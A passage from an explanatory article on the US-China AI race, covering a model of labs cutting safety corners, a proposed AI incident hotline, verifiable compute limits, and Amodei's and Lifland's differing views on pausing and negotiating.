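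Less fear of the adversary could also have drawbacks. If shortcuts mainly helped the adversary, for instance by making models easier to steal, less fearful labs would have a weaker reason to avoid them, although in the game they would still be careful. Münster's model also implies that allies who worry less about an outside contest put more effort into competing with each other.

The United States and China have taken small steps. In September 2026, the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomed the move. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI under human control.

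A hotline could stop either government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack. It would do little to reduce corner-cutting, because labs could not use it to learn how close their Chinese competitors were or to stop them from overtaking. Reducing corner-cutting would require limits that each country could verify, such as a cap on the computing power used for AI research.

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much depends on such a deal. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he wants the United States to keep its export controls while it negotiates. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious. If China still seemed determined to race, he would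 resume as slowly as possible without losing.

An early pause would be a fairly convincing sign of sincerity because it would require a sacrifice, but it would give up part of the lead before China had promised anything. Export controls protect the lead but may make China less willing to negotiate. Either approach would be easier if the two sides first agreed on how to verify a slowdown, since each could then test the other's sincerity without giving up much.

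Allied governments should also take part in the talks. If Washington and Beijing settled the limits alone, other coalition members might fear that the United States would trade away their interests, and hurry to build up their own labs before the limits took effect. Japan or Britain would have less reason to do so if the agreement guaranteed them access to the leading models and let their inspectors check both American and Chinese labs.
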